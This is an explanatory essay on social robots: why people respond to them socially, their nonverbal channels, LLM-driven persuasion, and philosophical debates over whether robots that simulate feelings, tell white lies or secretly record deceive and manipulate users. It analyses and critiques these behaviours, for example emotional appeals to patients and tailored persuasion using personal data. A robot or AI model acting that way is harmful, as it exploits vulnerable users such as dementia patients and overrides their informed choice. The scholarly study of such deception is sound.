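# Persuasive and deceptive social robots: the risk to users, the argument over robot personhood, and the role of physical form

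## Social robots and why people treat them as social beings

A social robot is a robot with a physical body, built to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or touch. Examples include Paro, a furry robotic seal that responds when people stroke it, and NAO and Pepper, two humanoids with stylised faces that often appear in experiments. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm, 2023) describes robots that teach children or coach people who want to lose weight, and one that recites the Heart Sutra in a Japanese temple. People tend to respond to these machines partly as they would to another person. Designers count on that response because a companion or tutor is less useful if people don't warm to it. Some philosophers worry that social robots deceive or manipulate their users because people respond to them this way.

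### What counts as a social robot

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* and derives from the Czech *robota*, roughly "forced labor". Many researchers are reluctant to define it. Nyholm reports that those who do usually mean a machine with a body, sensors that gather information about its surroundings, and actuators that let it respond in order to perform some task. A Roomba vacuum cleaner, which detects furniture and steers around it, fits that description, but it is not a social robot because it was not designed to interact with people.

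Industrial robots are even further from social robots, because a factory arm doesn't need a face or the ability to converse. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), the service-robot yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), follows ISO 8373:2021 in defining an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes, for automation in an industrial environment. About five million were in operation in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

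A chatbot talks with its user through text or a voice but has no body. A screen avatar adds a visible figure that can smile and nod, and some writers call avatars social robots too. Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, excludes them, and requires an autonomous, embodied agent that communicates with people to provide a service in a social setting. The exclusion is sensible, because an avatar cannot follow or touch its user. Torras thinks robots have more power to nudge people than phones or smart watches do, since a robot can follow its user around and its physical presence is more persuasive. Experiments are needed to measure how much the body adds.

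Torras's requirement of autonomy is harder to accept. The ISO standard has a similar requirement and classes a remotely operated manipulator as a "robotic device" instead of a robot. But in many experiments, known as Wizard of Oz studies, a hidden person controls the robot while participants believe it is autonomous, and some humanoids now on the market also depend on remote operators. The person facing the machine often cannot tell who or what controls it. For questions about persuasion and deception, it makes more sense to count these machines as social robots and then ask who controls them.

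### Anthropomorphism and the polite computer users

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to a thing. The word also covers design features that encourage this, such as a face or a first name. The habit is much older than robots. People see faces in random patterns and social meaning in the movements of plain geometric shapes, and a child may say that a teddy bear is sad. According to Nyholm, critics have treated anthropomorphism as a bias or category mistake that an enlightened adult should outgrow, while many roboticists treat it as a tool and give their machines happy and angry expressions, an introverted or extraverted personality, or even a gender.

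In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that people apply social rules to machines automatically, without believing that the machines have minds. This idea is known as "computers are social actors". Someone can deny that a computer has feelings and still be polite to it. Reeves and Nass argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures behaved socially, so social cues trigger the same reaction whatever their source.

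Their best-known experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are as polite to computers as they are to interviewers. When an interviewer asks for an opinion of the interviewer, people give a kinder answer than they would give to a third party. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure in detail. A computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what the student already knew, and then set a 12-question test. It marked the answers and praised its own teaching. The student then rated the computer's performance, either on that same machine or on an identical one in another room. The researchers had removed almost everything that might suggest a person. The program had no voice or picture, and it referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I". Even so, students who gave their ratings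 on the same machine scored it 5.6 on an index out of ten, compared with 4.5 from those who used the other machine.

The original experiment had only ten students in each condition, very few for a finding that so much later work on robots and chatbots relies on. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands and found no difference, with both groups giving an average of 5.7. Heyselaar concludes that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people get used to it, and cites robot tutors whose advantage over ordinary teaching disappeared after three weeks.

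That may be right, but other explanations also fit the data. The 1994 result could have been a fluke of a small sample, in which case nothing has faded. Or, as Heyselaar suggests, people today might assume that all computers share their data and so be polite on both machines. The scores are compatible with this, since both new groups rated the computer about as highly as the polite group did in 1994, though comparing scores across three decades and two countries is risky.

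The replication is evidence against the strong version of the theory, that everyone always responds socially to any machine. It tells us much less about robots, because a desktop computer with its social cues stripped out is very different from a talking humanoid. *One size fits all?*, a study from January 2026, provides more direct evidence. It took a task that measures how considerate people are to one another and applied it to robots. Participants treated robots less considerately than they treat humans, even after the researchers adapted the task. Similarly, in earlier work with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray, people cooperated more with other people than with robots. The question is still open for language models. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, from August 2026, argues that the social-actor effect should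 apply to them because they are still new and provide richer social cues than desktop computers did. The desktop result is a reason to test that expectation.

So people do respond socially to robots, but the response is weaker than the one they have to humans, and it may wear off.

### The channels a robot has

A text chatbot communicates only through words, while a robot can also use voice, gaze, gesture, distance, touch and appearance. Urakami and Seaborn (2022), in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*, define a nonverbal cue as any stimulus to which the receiver assigns meaning, whether or not the sender intended it. By this definition, the whine of a motor in a robot's arm can be a nonverbal cue, so a robot can give an impression that nobody designed.

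A speaker's tone of voice conveys attitude as well as the information in the words. Urakami and Seaborn note that listeners often interpret a flat synthetic voice as a lack of empathy, whatever the words are. Speech also raises expectations. The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, whom Torras quotes, observed that people expect intelligence from any robot that can hear and talk.

Gaze signals attention and intention. NAO cannot move its eyes, but turning its head works well enough as a substitute, according to *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research*, a review of studies with that robot. NAO can also draw a child's attention to an object by looking and pointing at it. *Music, body, and machine* cites work in which visual cues showed whose turn it was and a robot's posture conveyed emotion. *Studying Dynamics of Human Information Gathering Behaviors Using Social Robots* cites experiments that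 linked a storytelling robot's gestures to how well listeners remembered the details.

Distance and movement can make a robot seem deferential or pushy. *Toward understanding social cues and signals in human–robot interaction* describes an experiment on this with a faceless robot. The experimenters had it move around people either passively or assertively, and varied where it seemed to look by rotating the sensors on top of it, which a person could take for a head or eyes.

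Social robots can touch people, which chatbots and avatars cannot do. Between people, touch can express affection, and observers judge the person who initiates it to be warmer, more assertive and higher in status. In *The persuasive power of robot touch*, Hoffmann and Krämer (2021) had a NAO robot give advice to 48 students and touch some of them on the hand for no practical reason. The students it touched complied more often with a request from the robot and reported better feelings. They did not rate the robot more highly, which suggests that touch can influence people without improving their opinion of whoever touches them. Touch can also backfire, as in an earlier experiment the paper describes, where people watched a horror film with a small humanoid robot. Those who held its artificially warmed hand felt more friendship towards it than those who did not touch it, but also more fear.

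A robot's appearance shapes people's impressions before it moves or speaks. Round shapes with smooth edges make a pleasant impression and sharp ones a formal or negative impression, and designers choose accordingly. Pepper looks friendly, while the K5 security robot is sturdy and intimidating. Some designers also imitate involuntary signs of life. The robot Flobi blushes with red lights in its cheeks, and another team built a stuffed bear with breath, a heartbeat and a changing temperature. Urakami and Seaborn recommend such cues because they make a robot seem alive, which is also why critics of deceptive robots object to them.

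None of these channels is precise. When one team changed the colour of a robot's eyes, people reacted in many different ways. In another study, Japanese and Australian participants differed in how humanlike and how intelligent they found the same android. Using several channels to convey the same message strengthens it, while contradictory signals confuse people.

### From scripts to language models

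For most of the field's history, people wrote a social robot's lines in advance or typed them from the next room. A robot connected to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now hold an open conversation on almost any subject, and its makers no longer know beforehand what it will say.

In *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) explain that the designer of a scripted robot chooses its behaviour directly, while the designer of a generative robot can only shape the information that its behaviour comes from. This information consists of the training data, the written instructions, and any documents or records the system can look up. They divide it into information about the system itself (its role and personality), the user, and the context.

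Information about the user matters most for persuasion. It can come from records made before the conversation or from what the user reveals during it, and a system that stores this information can use it again later. Vonschallen and colleagues cite studies in which messages adapted to a person's personality, political ideology or moral outlook had more influence than generic ones. In another study, agents with information about users' demographics and perceptions of risk were more successful at changing their views of genetically modified food. A robot in a nursing home could use such information to help a resident, for instance by mentioning an upcoming event to encourage them to go to therapy. The personality a language model presents is also less stable than a person's and may shift mid-conversation, which users could experience as manipulative.

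Much of this evidence comes from text systems, so it shows how words affect people but not how a robot's physical presence does. Older robot experiments measured how people reacted to persuasive messages that researchers had written. A generative robot composes its own messages for the particular person in front of it, so results from scripted robots may well understate how persuasive newer robots can be.

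### What people could buy or meet in 2026

Many robots are sold for the home, but few of them are social. Manufacturers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, up 37%, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), and these were mainly machines for housework. IFR has a separate class for companions, robots whose main purpose is to interact with and entertain people at home, but the release has no figure for them or for talking toys. All its numbers come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry.

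The robots people are most likely to meet in public places guide visitors or give out information. These and telepresence robots make up most of the hospitality category, the second-largest among the almost 250,000 professional service robots that the IFR counted for 2025. KEENON Robotics' *Global Commercial Service Robot Shipments Leader KEENON Puts Humanoids to Work* (2026) reports that over 150,000 commercial service robots were shipped worldwide that year. KEENON makes delivery and cleaning robots, and many of the machines in that total presumably have little social interaction with people beyond asking them to move out of the way.

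Humanoids get most of the attention but are still rare. IFR counted about 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 cm) sold in 2025 for commercial and professional use. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites a much higher estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot: about 20,000 installed that year, with only the low thousands doing any work. Zhou said most of the others went to buyers who wanted entertainment. The two figures need not conflict, since IFR leaves out smaller models and robots for research or entertainment. If Zhou is right, humanoids are now used mainly for entertainment, which depends on how people respond to them.

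NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is the humanoid that has come closest to ordinary homes. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gave the price in July as $20,000, or $499 a month, and expected the robot in American homes towards the end of 2026. It has sensitive, tendon-driven hands, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, points out that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. NEO was on sale by October, with an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlling it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Its owner may therefore sometimes be dealing with a stranger rather than a machine.

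### Moral status and legal personhood

In 2017 Saudi Arabia named Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, an honorary citizen. Critics replied that the robot was a deception because its makers presented its intelligence as far more advanced than it was. The episode blurred the distinction between moral status and legal personhood. A being has moral status if it is owed moral consideration for its own sake, as most people think a dog is. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, which a company has and a dog generally does not.

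The Sophia affair also illustrates the three questions that social robots raise. Does the robot mislead the people who interact with it, about the world or about itself? Does its body matter, when a chatbot can produce the same words? And if robots do mislead people, should that affect their moral or legal standing?

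## What counts as persuasion, manipulation and deception by a robot

Persuading someone means changing what they believe or do by communicating with them, without force. Suppose a care robot is trying to get a patient to take her blood-pressure pill. It persuades her honestly if it tells her, truthfully, that the pill lowers her blood pressure and that her readings went up the last time she stopped taking it. Manipulation is influencing someone by exploiting or bypassing their judgement, and deception is creating a false impression. Either can happen without the other, though people often confuse the two.

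Manipulation can rely entirely on true statements. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes a surgeon who chooses the first wording to steer the patient. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation, but if it is, the surgeon has manipulated the patient without creating any false belief. Deception can also benefit the person deceived, as when a carer tells a grieving woman something comforting and untrue.

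### The robot that will be sad

Now suppose the care robot stops giving medical reasons and says it will be sad if the patient skips her pill. Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation that would settle whether this counts. Most proposed definitions fall roughly into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

In an influential version of the first idea, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. By that definition the robot's remark doesn't look manipulative, because the patient hears it and probably knows what it is for. It would look manipulative if the company had tested a dozen appeals on thousands of patients and kept the one that worked best on people like her. She would know that the robot was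 appealing to her sympathy, but she couldn't easily find out why. A well-known problem with the definition is that people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulation even though both are hard not to notice, and the robot's remark is very close to a guilt trip.

Robert Noggle's trickery account does better here. As Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a manipulator on this account tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The robot's designers presumably think that it has no feelings, so in their view the patient has nothing to feel guilty about. If they wrote the remark to make her feel guilty, they were trying to give her an emotion that doesn't fit the facts, which is manipulation on Noggle's account. If the robot said instead that her daughter would be worried, and this was true, the patient's concern would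 fit the facts and the remark would not be manipulative on this account. Klenk accepts that the trickery view avoids the counterexamples that undermined the definition by hidden influence, but still rejects it.

This account of manipulation is hard to apply to robots because it depends on what the influencer thinks and intends. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) names such accounts for this feature. The account works for a robot with scripted lines, because a person wrote them. When a language model composes the lines, it may be that nobody at the company has considered whether guilt towards a robot is fitting. The intention might be found in an earlier decision, such as instructing the robot to get patients to take their pills or giving it a sad voice. But a company that never thought about the matter would still be innocent of manipulation, which seems too generous.

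On the third view, the remark is manipulative if it pressures the patient by making refusal unpleasant. The encyclopedia lists emotional blackmail as a manipulative tactic and gives the example of a man who makes clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship if a woman doesn't do as he wants. A robot's sadness will put no pressure on a patient who finds the machine silly, but it may put a great deal on one who is lonely and fond of it. For her, the line about the daughter could be pressure too, even though it is true.

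The robot's remark is odd because it offers the patient a reason its makers don't believe in, and the trickery account comes closest to explaining this. The pressure account explains why this matters more for some patients than for others. None of the three accounts covers whether the pill is good for her. It presumably is, and that may justify the remark, but the remark is still manipulative.

### Does deception require an intention?

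The dispute about intention is sharper in the case of deception. A retreat sponsored by two British research councils produced a set of principles for robotics. The fourth is that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users. Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, are sceptical about how it applies. They define deception as the intentional creation of false beliefs. They also require that a robot's design mislead people into thinking it is a real human or animal, and very few robots do that to anyone for more than a short time. They think the deception is wrong only if the deceiver intends to get the other person to do something that serves the deceiver's interests.

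Amanda and Noel Sharkey replied in 2021 that one should look at the person who ends up with the false belief. The viceroy butterfly is edible but has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible, and nobody intended the resemblance. Their human example is doll therapy, in which carers give baby dolls to people with dementia to stir memories and start conversations. The manufacturers made the dolls as children's toys, yet many patients come to believe that the doll is a real baby, try to feed it, and are even prepared to give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

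These two examples don't support quite the same conclusion. The viceroy has kept its markings because they fool birds, and one definition from biology, which the Sharkeys quote, requires a false signal to benefit whoever sends it. A doll's face has no such history. The toy company didn't give it that face to fool people with dementia. So the butterfly is evidence that deception can do without intention, as long as the misleading feature is there because it misleads. The doll is supposed to get rid of that condition as well, and a sceptic could fairly reply that the patient has simply made a mistake. (A carer who hands over the doll knowing what the patient will take it for is another matter.)

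Both sides have applied their definitions to Paro, the robotic seal. Sorell and Draper see no deception in its use, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to believe that it is a real seal. The Sharkeys accept that the manufacturers had no such intention and wanted an object that would remind people of a pet and relieve stress. They still call it deception if Paro's appearance and movements give someone the illusion that it is sentient.

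Paro seems closer to the butterfly than to the doll. Its makers chose a seal deliberately. As Carli explains in *Social robotics and deception*, people have fewer expectations of a seal than of a cat or a dog, so a fairly simple machine can affect their emotions. Carli distinguishes anthropomorphism, the user's tendency, from "anthropomorphisation", the developer's deliberate choice of features that trigger that tendency. Carli argues that, whatever the developers intended, they had the expertise to foresee the effect of those features and correct it where it might do harm.

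Two care home residents might each have a Paro on their lap, one knowing it is a machine and liking the feel of it, the other believing it is an animal that has grown fond of her. According to Sorell and Draper, Paro deceives neither resident, but according to the Sharkeys it deceives the second. The Sharkeys' view is more useful because it identifies the resident whose situation needs thinking about, while Sorell and Draper's establishes only that the manufacturer meant no harm.

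Intention matters more for blame, but it doesn't settle the question. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* that present robots can't intend anything, because intention requires consciousness, and that their designers usually care more about making communication natural than about giving users false beliefs. He adds that even deliberate deception can be acceptable. Few people object, for example, to showing young children films in which bears and rabbits talk. The Sharkeys agree that intention doesn't decide whether a deception is wrong, and would judge the deception by its likely impact on individuals and society.

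### Ulterior motives

*Reasoning About Deceit*, by Bridewell and Isaac, instead starts from the standing norms of normal conversation, such as being truthful, relevant, brief and polite. These norms can conflict, and a speaker tries to satisfy as many of them as possible. In this account, deception happens when the speaker ranks an ulterior motive above the norms.

Their example is a used-car salesman who says, "These wheels are in great condition." He may be lying, in which case the wheels are bad. He may be bullshitting, in which case he has no idea what condition they are in. Or he may be paltering, which means the wheels are fine but he mentions them to distract from another fault in the car. So checking whether each statement is true is not enough to detect deception. The account also partly resolves the dispute over intention. An intent to deceive is one possible ulterior motive, but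 so is wanting to sell the car without caring what the customer believes about the wheels.

This fits robots rather well, because a programmer can rank goals in a machine without anyone having to decide whether it has a mind. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher (2020) points out that even the simplest algorithm has some output that it "aims" to produce. He objects that Bridewell and Isaac concentrate on speech, when a robot can also mislead people by turning its head or whimpering. He therefore proposes that a robot deceives when (a) it uses a signal, either speech or an anthropomorphic cue, (b) this use violates the expectations people normally attach to the signal, usually because the signal is false or misleading, and (c) this serves an ulterior end, either the robot's own or somebody else's.

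The third condition excludes malfunctions, such as a robot that gives the wrong day because its clock has stopped. The end doesn't have to be bad, and Paro easily meets the condition because its lifelike movements serve to comfort people. The argument about Paro would have to be about the second condition. People expect a seal that responds to stroking to be alive, but they don't expect that of a toy, and which expectation applies depends on what the person holding Paro takes it to be.

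Danaher then divides robotic deception according to what the signal is about:

- In external state deception, the robot misleads someone about the world outside itself. A diagnostic robot might give a patient a false impression of her health in order to tempt her into treatment she doesn't need.
- In superficial state deception, the robot signals an ability or inner state that it lacks. Painted eyes on a robot that can't see are a simple example, and simulated affection is the one people argue about. Danaher doubts that this is usually deception at all, because of his ethical behaviourism, the view that consistent outward behaviour is sufficient evidence for how we ought to treat a being.
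- In hidden state deception, the robot conceals an ability or inner state that it has. Its eyes turn away from the user, for instance, while a concealed camera goes on recording. Danaher regards this as a form of betrayal.

He sees nothing philosophically special about external deception, and would hold robots to the same rules as people. Critics often group the other two kinds together as "dishonest anthropomorphism", but a robot can do one without the other. For example, the robot with the concealed camera may also have working eyes, so it would be hiding one ability without faking another.

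Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested how ordinary people judge deception by robots. Each of 498 participants read one of three short stories. In the first, a care robot lies to an elderly woman about her dead husband. In the second, a housekeeping robot in a rented home secretly records the guests. In the third, a shop robot expresses pain while helping a colleague move something heavy. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers rated the recording the most deceptive, at 78, followed by the lie at 62 and the expression of pain at 60. On an approval scale from −100 to +100, they mildly approved of the lie (+23) but disapproved of the expression of pain (−39) and strongly disapproved of the recording (−75).

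So people can find two acts equally deceptive and still judge them very differently. But the ratings don't show that people approve of external state deception in general, because each type of deception had only one story, and the lie to Maria was kind. Approval would surely have been much lower if the robot had invented an illness to sell a treatment. The ratings probably depend on the motive at least as much as on the type of deception.

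### Whose motives?

Danaher calls the question of whose motives a robot's signals really serve the "Cyrano" question, after Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*. In the play, Cyrano loves Roxane but writes love letters to her on behalf of the more handsome Christian, and she falls in love with a man who doesn't exist. Danaher thinks the question is crucial to judging every form of robotic deception, since whoever is behind the robot may have benign or malicious motives.

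In the pill example, if the hospital wrote the robot's line about being sad, the motive is probably the patient's health. If the drug's manufacturer paid for the robot, the motive may be sales, but the line would sound exactly the same. To tell the difference, the patient needs to know who owns the robot and who gave it its instructions.

The readers in Rosero and colleagues' experiment seem to have asked something similar. When the researchers invited them to name anyone besides the robot who had been deceptive, 111 of the roughly 160 who read about the hidden recording named the owner or manager of the property. Most readers of the other two stories named no one. That makes sense, because a secret recording is of no obvious use to a robot, so a reader wonders who will watch it.

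The play also suggests that a benign motive alone doesn't justify deception. Cyrano's feelings were sincere, but he still denied Roxane the chance to decide about the right man. The tragedy is that she would have loved him if she had known who was writing.

### White lies and placebos

Most people accept some deception between humans, and several roboticists argue that robots will need to be able to deceive too if they are to fit into human company. The usual example is a white lie. Bridewell and Isaac imagine that Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer, and Alistair tells him he is the best. On their account, politeness and truthfulness are both standing norms, and here politeness outranked truthfulness, so strictly speaking there may be no ulterior motive and therefore no deception. But Will now has a false belief about his singing, and he later auditions for *American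 Idol*, where the judges laugh at him. Anyone who judges deception by its effect on the person left with the false belief will say that Alistair deceived Will, even if he did it out of kindness.

Placebos are a harder case because the deceiver aims to improve the patient's health and may well succeed. The philosopher Sissela Bok discusses them alongside the lies people used to tell the sick and dying to protect them. Those lies are now uncommon, which is a reason for some caution. The people who told them were confident they were being kind, and the patients had no say. A company that decides which comforting falsehoods its care robots may tell is in the same position, but its decision affects many more patients.

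That doesn't make the lie to Maria wrong. Of the readers who offered one of the common justifications for it, 64 said it prevented harm and 34 said it spared her feelings, while only ten said it had no justification. But the story was about a single lie. A robot that lives with Maria would have to keep up the lie every time she asked, and presumably invent more details when she asked where her husband was.

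### Magic, ice cream and consent

People who buy tickets to a magic show choose to be deceived. Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who worked for Apple, argued in 1993 that interface designers can learn from stage magic, including its ethics. A magician plays a character with supernatural powers but doesn't claim to have them outside the theatre. Similarly, a designer may create a warm and intelligent character as long as users know there is a machine behind it.

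Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, takes up the comparison but thinks Tognazzini leaves the audience too passive. Without spectators there is no act, and someone who treats a robot as a companion is helping to perform the companionship. Coeckelbergh prefers to ask what is going on in the performance and whether it is good for the people involved, rather than talk of illusion and reality. The performance needn't be a problem if everyone knows it is a show, but it is one if somebody claims that the machine really has emotions.

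Coeckelbergh's attention to the user's part is welcome, but he may still need the idea of deception, since claiming that a machine has emotions is a problem only if the claim is false or at least unfounded. Carli also objects that a robot's lifelike features are designed and don't depend on the user imagining them, so a user may slide from pretending into believing. The Sharkeys think an audience that knows something about robotics can enjoy the show while trying to work out how it is done. They are less hopeful about very young children and older people with cognitive limitations, who may not realize they are watching a show.

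*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) tested playful deception on a robot's users. The experiment was based on Turkish ice cream vendors, who tease customers by holding out a cone on a long rod and pulling it away several times before handing it over. The robot arm held a 55 cm carbon-fibre rod with an imitation cone attached by a magnet, and a sensor tracked the participant's hand so that the robot could dodge it. The arm had five tricks, including bouncing the cone from side to side and swinging it away in a large arc at the last moment. The team recruited 91 people and analysed data from 90. Each participant received the cone once in the ordinary way and once with the tricks, in random order, and the teasing was short, medium or long depending on the group.

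People rated the teasing robot as more deceptive, but they felt more pleasure, engagement and challenge with it, and it seemed slightly more competent. They also rated it as less reliable, transparent, benevolent, ethical and safe, and felt less competent themselves. The drops in reliability and perceived safety each had an effect size of 0.50, and the rise in pleasure had one of 0.45, on a measure where 0.14 counts as large. The length of the teasing made no significant difference to any of these ratings, and whether the person got hold of the cone made no significant difference to perceived safety.

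Deception may not have caused all of this. The teasing robot also swung a rod close to people's hands, which didn't happen in the other condition, and that alone might make a machine feel less safe. A robot that keeps pulling the cone away is also less reliable at handing it over, so the lower reliability rating may be accurate. A third condition with equally fast movements and no trick would have helped isolate the effect of deception. The experiment also covers only one brief laboratory encounter with a faceless arm, so it provides little evidence about a companion that teases its owner every day.

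The researchers told participants to expect a handover and didn't mention any tricks, which is important for the question of consent. Customers at a real stand have often watched the tricks being played on the person in front of them, but participants in the laboratory had to work out for themselves that it was a game. Most presumably did so after a feint or two, though the next feint could still fool them about where the cone was going.

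*Performing Deception* (Rappert, 2022) describes the audience at a magic show as being in a cognitive bind, because they know that what they seem to be seeing is impossible. They have no false belief about whether magic is real, but they do have false beliefs about which hand the coin is in. A spectator who loses track of the coin has been deceived, but she is not wronged, because she chose to be. Someone who knows that Paro is a machine and enjoys treating it as a pet has no false belief about it, so there is no deception for her consent to excuse.

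People can give either kind of consent only to what they know about. An owner who enjoys a robot's pretended affection hasn't thereby agreed to let the manufacturer use it to sell her things, and a resident who takes Paro for a live seal hasn't agreed to anything. Knowledge also protects people less against manipulation than against deception. The patient with the pill may know that the robot can't be sad and still take the pill because she can't bear to see it hang its head. Nobody has deceived her, but if the designers counted on that reaction and thought it as unfounded as she does, it would still be manipulation under the trickery account.

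## Whether a robot that acts as if it feels deceives its user

Sony's robot dog AIBO could express six "emotions", including happiness, anger and fear, by wagging its tail, moving its body or changing the colour and shape of its eyes. Sony's publicity insisted that AIBO was "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", not a toy. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, replied that it had no emotions. He argued that a lonely owner could get much out of such a pet only if they were deluded about what it was, and that it was wrong to build robots that relied on this delusion.

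Critics have since made similar charges against social robots in general. Spelled out, the charge is that:

1. the robot gives signs of caring about its user, or of having some other feeling;
2. it has no such feeling;
3. the user comes to believe that it does, or acts as if it did;
4. this wrongs the user or causes harm.

This is what Danaher calls superficial state deception. Much depends on the "or" in the third line. The people who see social meaning in moving geometric shapes don't believe that the shapes have minds. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, connects this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we make sense of a thing's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Someone who says that a robot dog is sulking may only be taking this stance. If so, she has no false belief, and it is hard to see how the robot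 has deceived her.

### Seeing the world as it is

Sparrow argues that a dog can be company because it has experiences of its own and can share a walk with its owner, whereas a robot has no experiences to share. He concludes that love or grief for a robot is misdirected, and that a robot warrants only the feelings a person might reasonably have for a car, a wristwatch or an antique settee. He calls anything warmer "morally deplorable" sentimentality.

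Sparrow bases this on a duty he thinks people have to themselves to see the world accurately. He admits that the duty is weak, since some self-deception does people good. An exaggerated idea of one's abilities, for example, can improve performance. But he thinks the duty applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship. Even then he finds the owner more foolish than unethical. He reserves his moral criticism for people who make or give such a robot while intending or foreseeing that someone will take it for more than it is. He sees nothing wrong with giving an elderly relative a robot dog as one might give her a video game, but he thinks anyone who gives it hoping she will treat it as a real pet has wronged her.

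Sparrow supports this with a version of the "experience machine". Suppose we could connect our grandparents to a virtual reality in which they went to parties, danced and skied, while they lay in a drab room in a nursing home. They might be delighted. Sparrow thinks few of us would accept this as a solution to their loneliness, even if they knew about the simulation and preferred it. He adds that if happiness doesn't have to depend on an accurate view of the world, it would be simpler to give them antidepressants or opiates.

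The comparison seems too strong for a robot pet. The grandparents who don't know about the simulation are wrong about nearly everything in their lives, while a care home resident who mistakes a robot seal for a live one is wrong about one object. It is also odd to hold someone with dementia to a duty she may be unable to fulfil. Sparrow's criticism of the makers is more convincing. It requires only that they knowingly lead someone into a mistake she wouldn't want to make, whether or not she has the duty.

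That leaves the owner who knows her pet is a machine and says she loves it anyway. Sparrow argues that if she really loves it as she would a living pet, she must have mistaken beliefs at a subconscious level. This is the weakest step in his argument because it assumes that the feeling requires the belief, which is the point in dispute. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, describes the same puzzle, that people's feelings for robot pets appear genuine although the robots don't seem to deserve them. But people also cry when a character in a film dies, and nobody concludes that they subconsciously think the character was real. Sparrow could reply that filmgoers don't go home and look after the character for years. That is a real difference, though it might show only that the owner spends longer engaged in make-believe.

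### Simulated love

The other influential critic is Sherry Turkle of MIT, who has spent decades interviewing people about their machines. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (2007), she describes how robots and other "relational artifacts" began to present themselves as having feelings and needs. In a later piece, which Danaher quotes, she allowed that simulated thinking might be real thinking but insisted that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love".

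Simulating something sometimes amounts to doing it. A program that simulates adding two numbers has added them, but a program that simulates a storm produces no rain. Turkle holds that simulated thinking can be real thinking, but that simulated feeling is never real feeling. Most people would probably agree, but her slogan leaves the difference unexplained.

Turkle's own examples also suggest that her complaint is only partly about deception. Slee (2012), in *Alone Together II*, recounts one from her book *Alone Together*, in which a robot called Domo touched its designer, Aaron Edsinger. Edsinger probably knew as well as anyone what was inside Domo, yet he said that part of him was trying to say that Domo cared. Turkle (2007) also mentions a graduate student who would trade in her boyfriend for a sophisticated Japanese robot if it produced "caring behavior", and who said she would be happy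 to help produce the illusion that somebody was with her.

Neither of them is deceived in any ordinary sense. The student knows what she would be getting and thinks it would be good enough, which seems to be what alarms Turkle. Turkle may well be right to be alarmed, but if so, telling users the truth about robots won't solve the problem. The problem also isn't specific to robots. According to Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024), Turkle now makes the same complaint about chatbots that act as therapists and companions. A critic at The Society Pages objects that she never systematically defines intimacy or authenticity, so it is hard to tell what the student would be missing.

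### Harms people have seen and harms they fear

The Sharkeys are more concerned with what might happen to the people involved. Their most serious worry is that babies whose parents leave them with a robot for long periods might fail to form a secure attachment to anyone. Testing this would be unethical, so they rely on indirect evidence from children in Romanian orphanages who had little human contact, and from Harry Harlow's experiments, in which young monkeys had only wire or cloth "mothers". That evidence shows how much damage a lack of care can do. It applies to robots only if they replace people almost entirely, and then the harm would come from the lack of people, whether or not the baby believed anything about the robot.

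For older children, the fear is that a companion that always listens and agrees will teach them nothing about give and take, and that they may come to prefer it to other children. The Sharkeys themselves call these risks speculative. Researchers have observed toddlers in a day-care centre bonding with a robot over five months, but they have not observed the feared harm.

The Sharkeys also fear that people with dementia might neglect their human relationships in favour of a robot, or become anxious about it. Relatives might visit a resident less often because they think the robot is keeping her company. She would then suffer from their false belief, even if the robot had never deceived her. Similarly, whoever leaves a robot in charge of a child may be mistaken about how much it understands. In the Sharkeys' example, the child picks up a pair of scissors, and the robot may not be able to tell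 whether the child is going to cut paper or poke them into a toaster.

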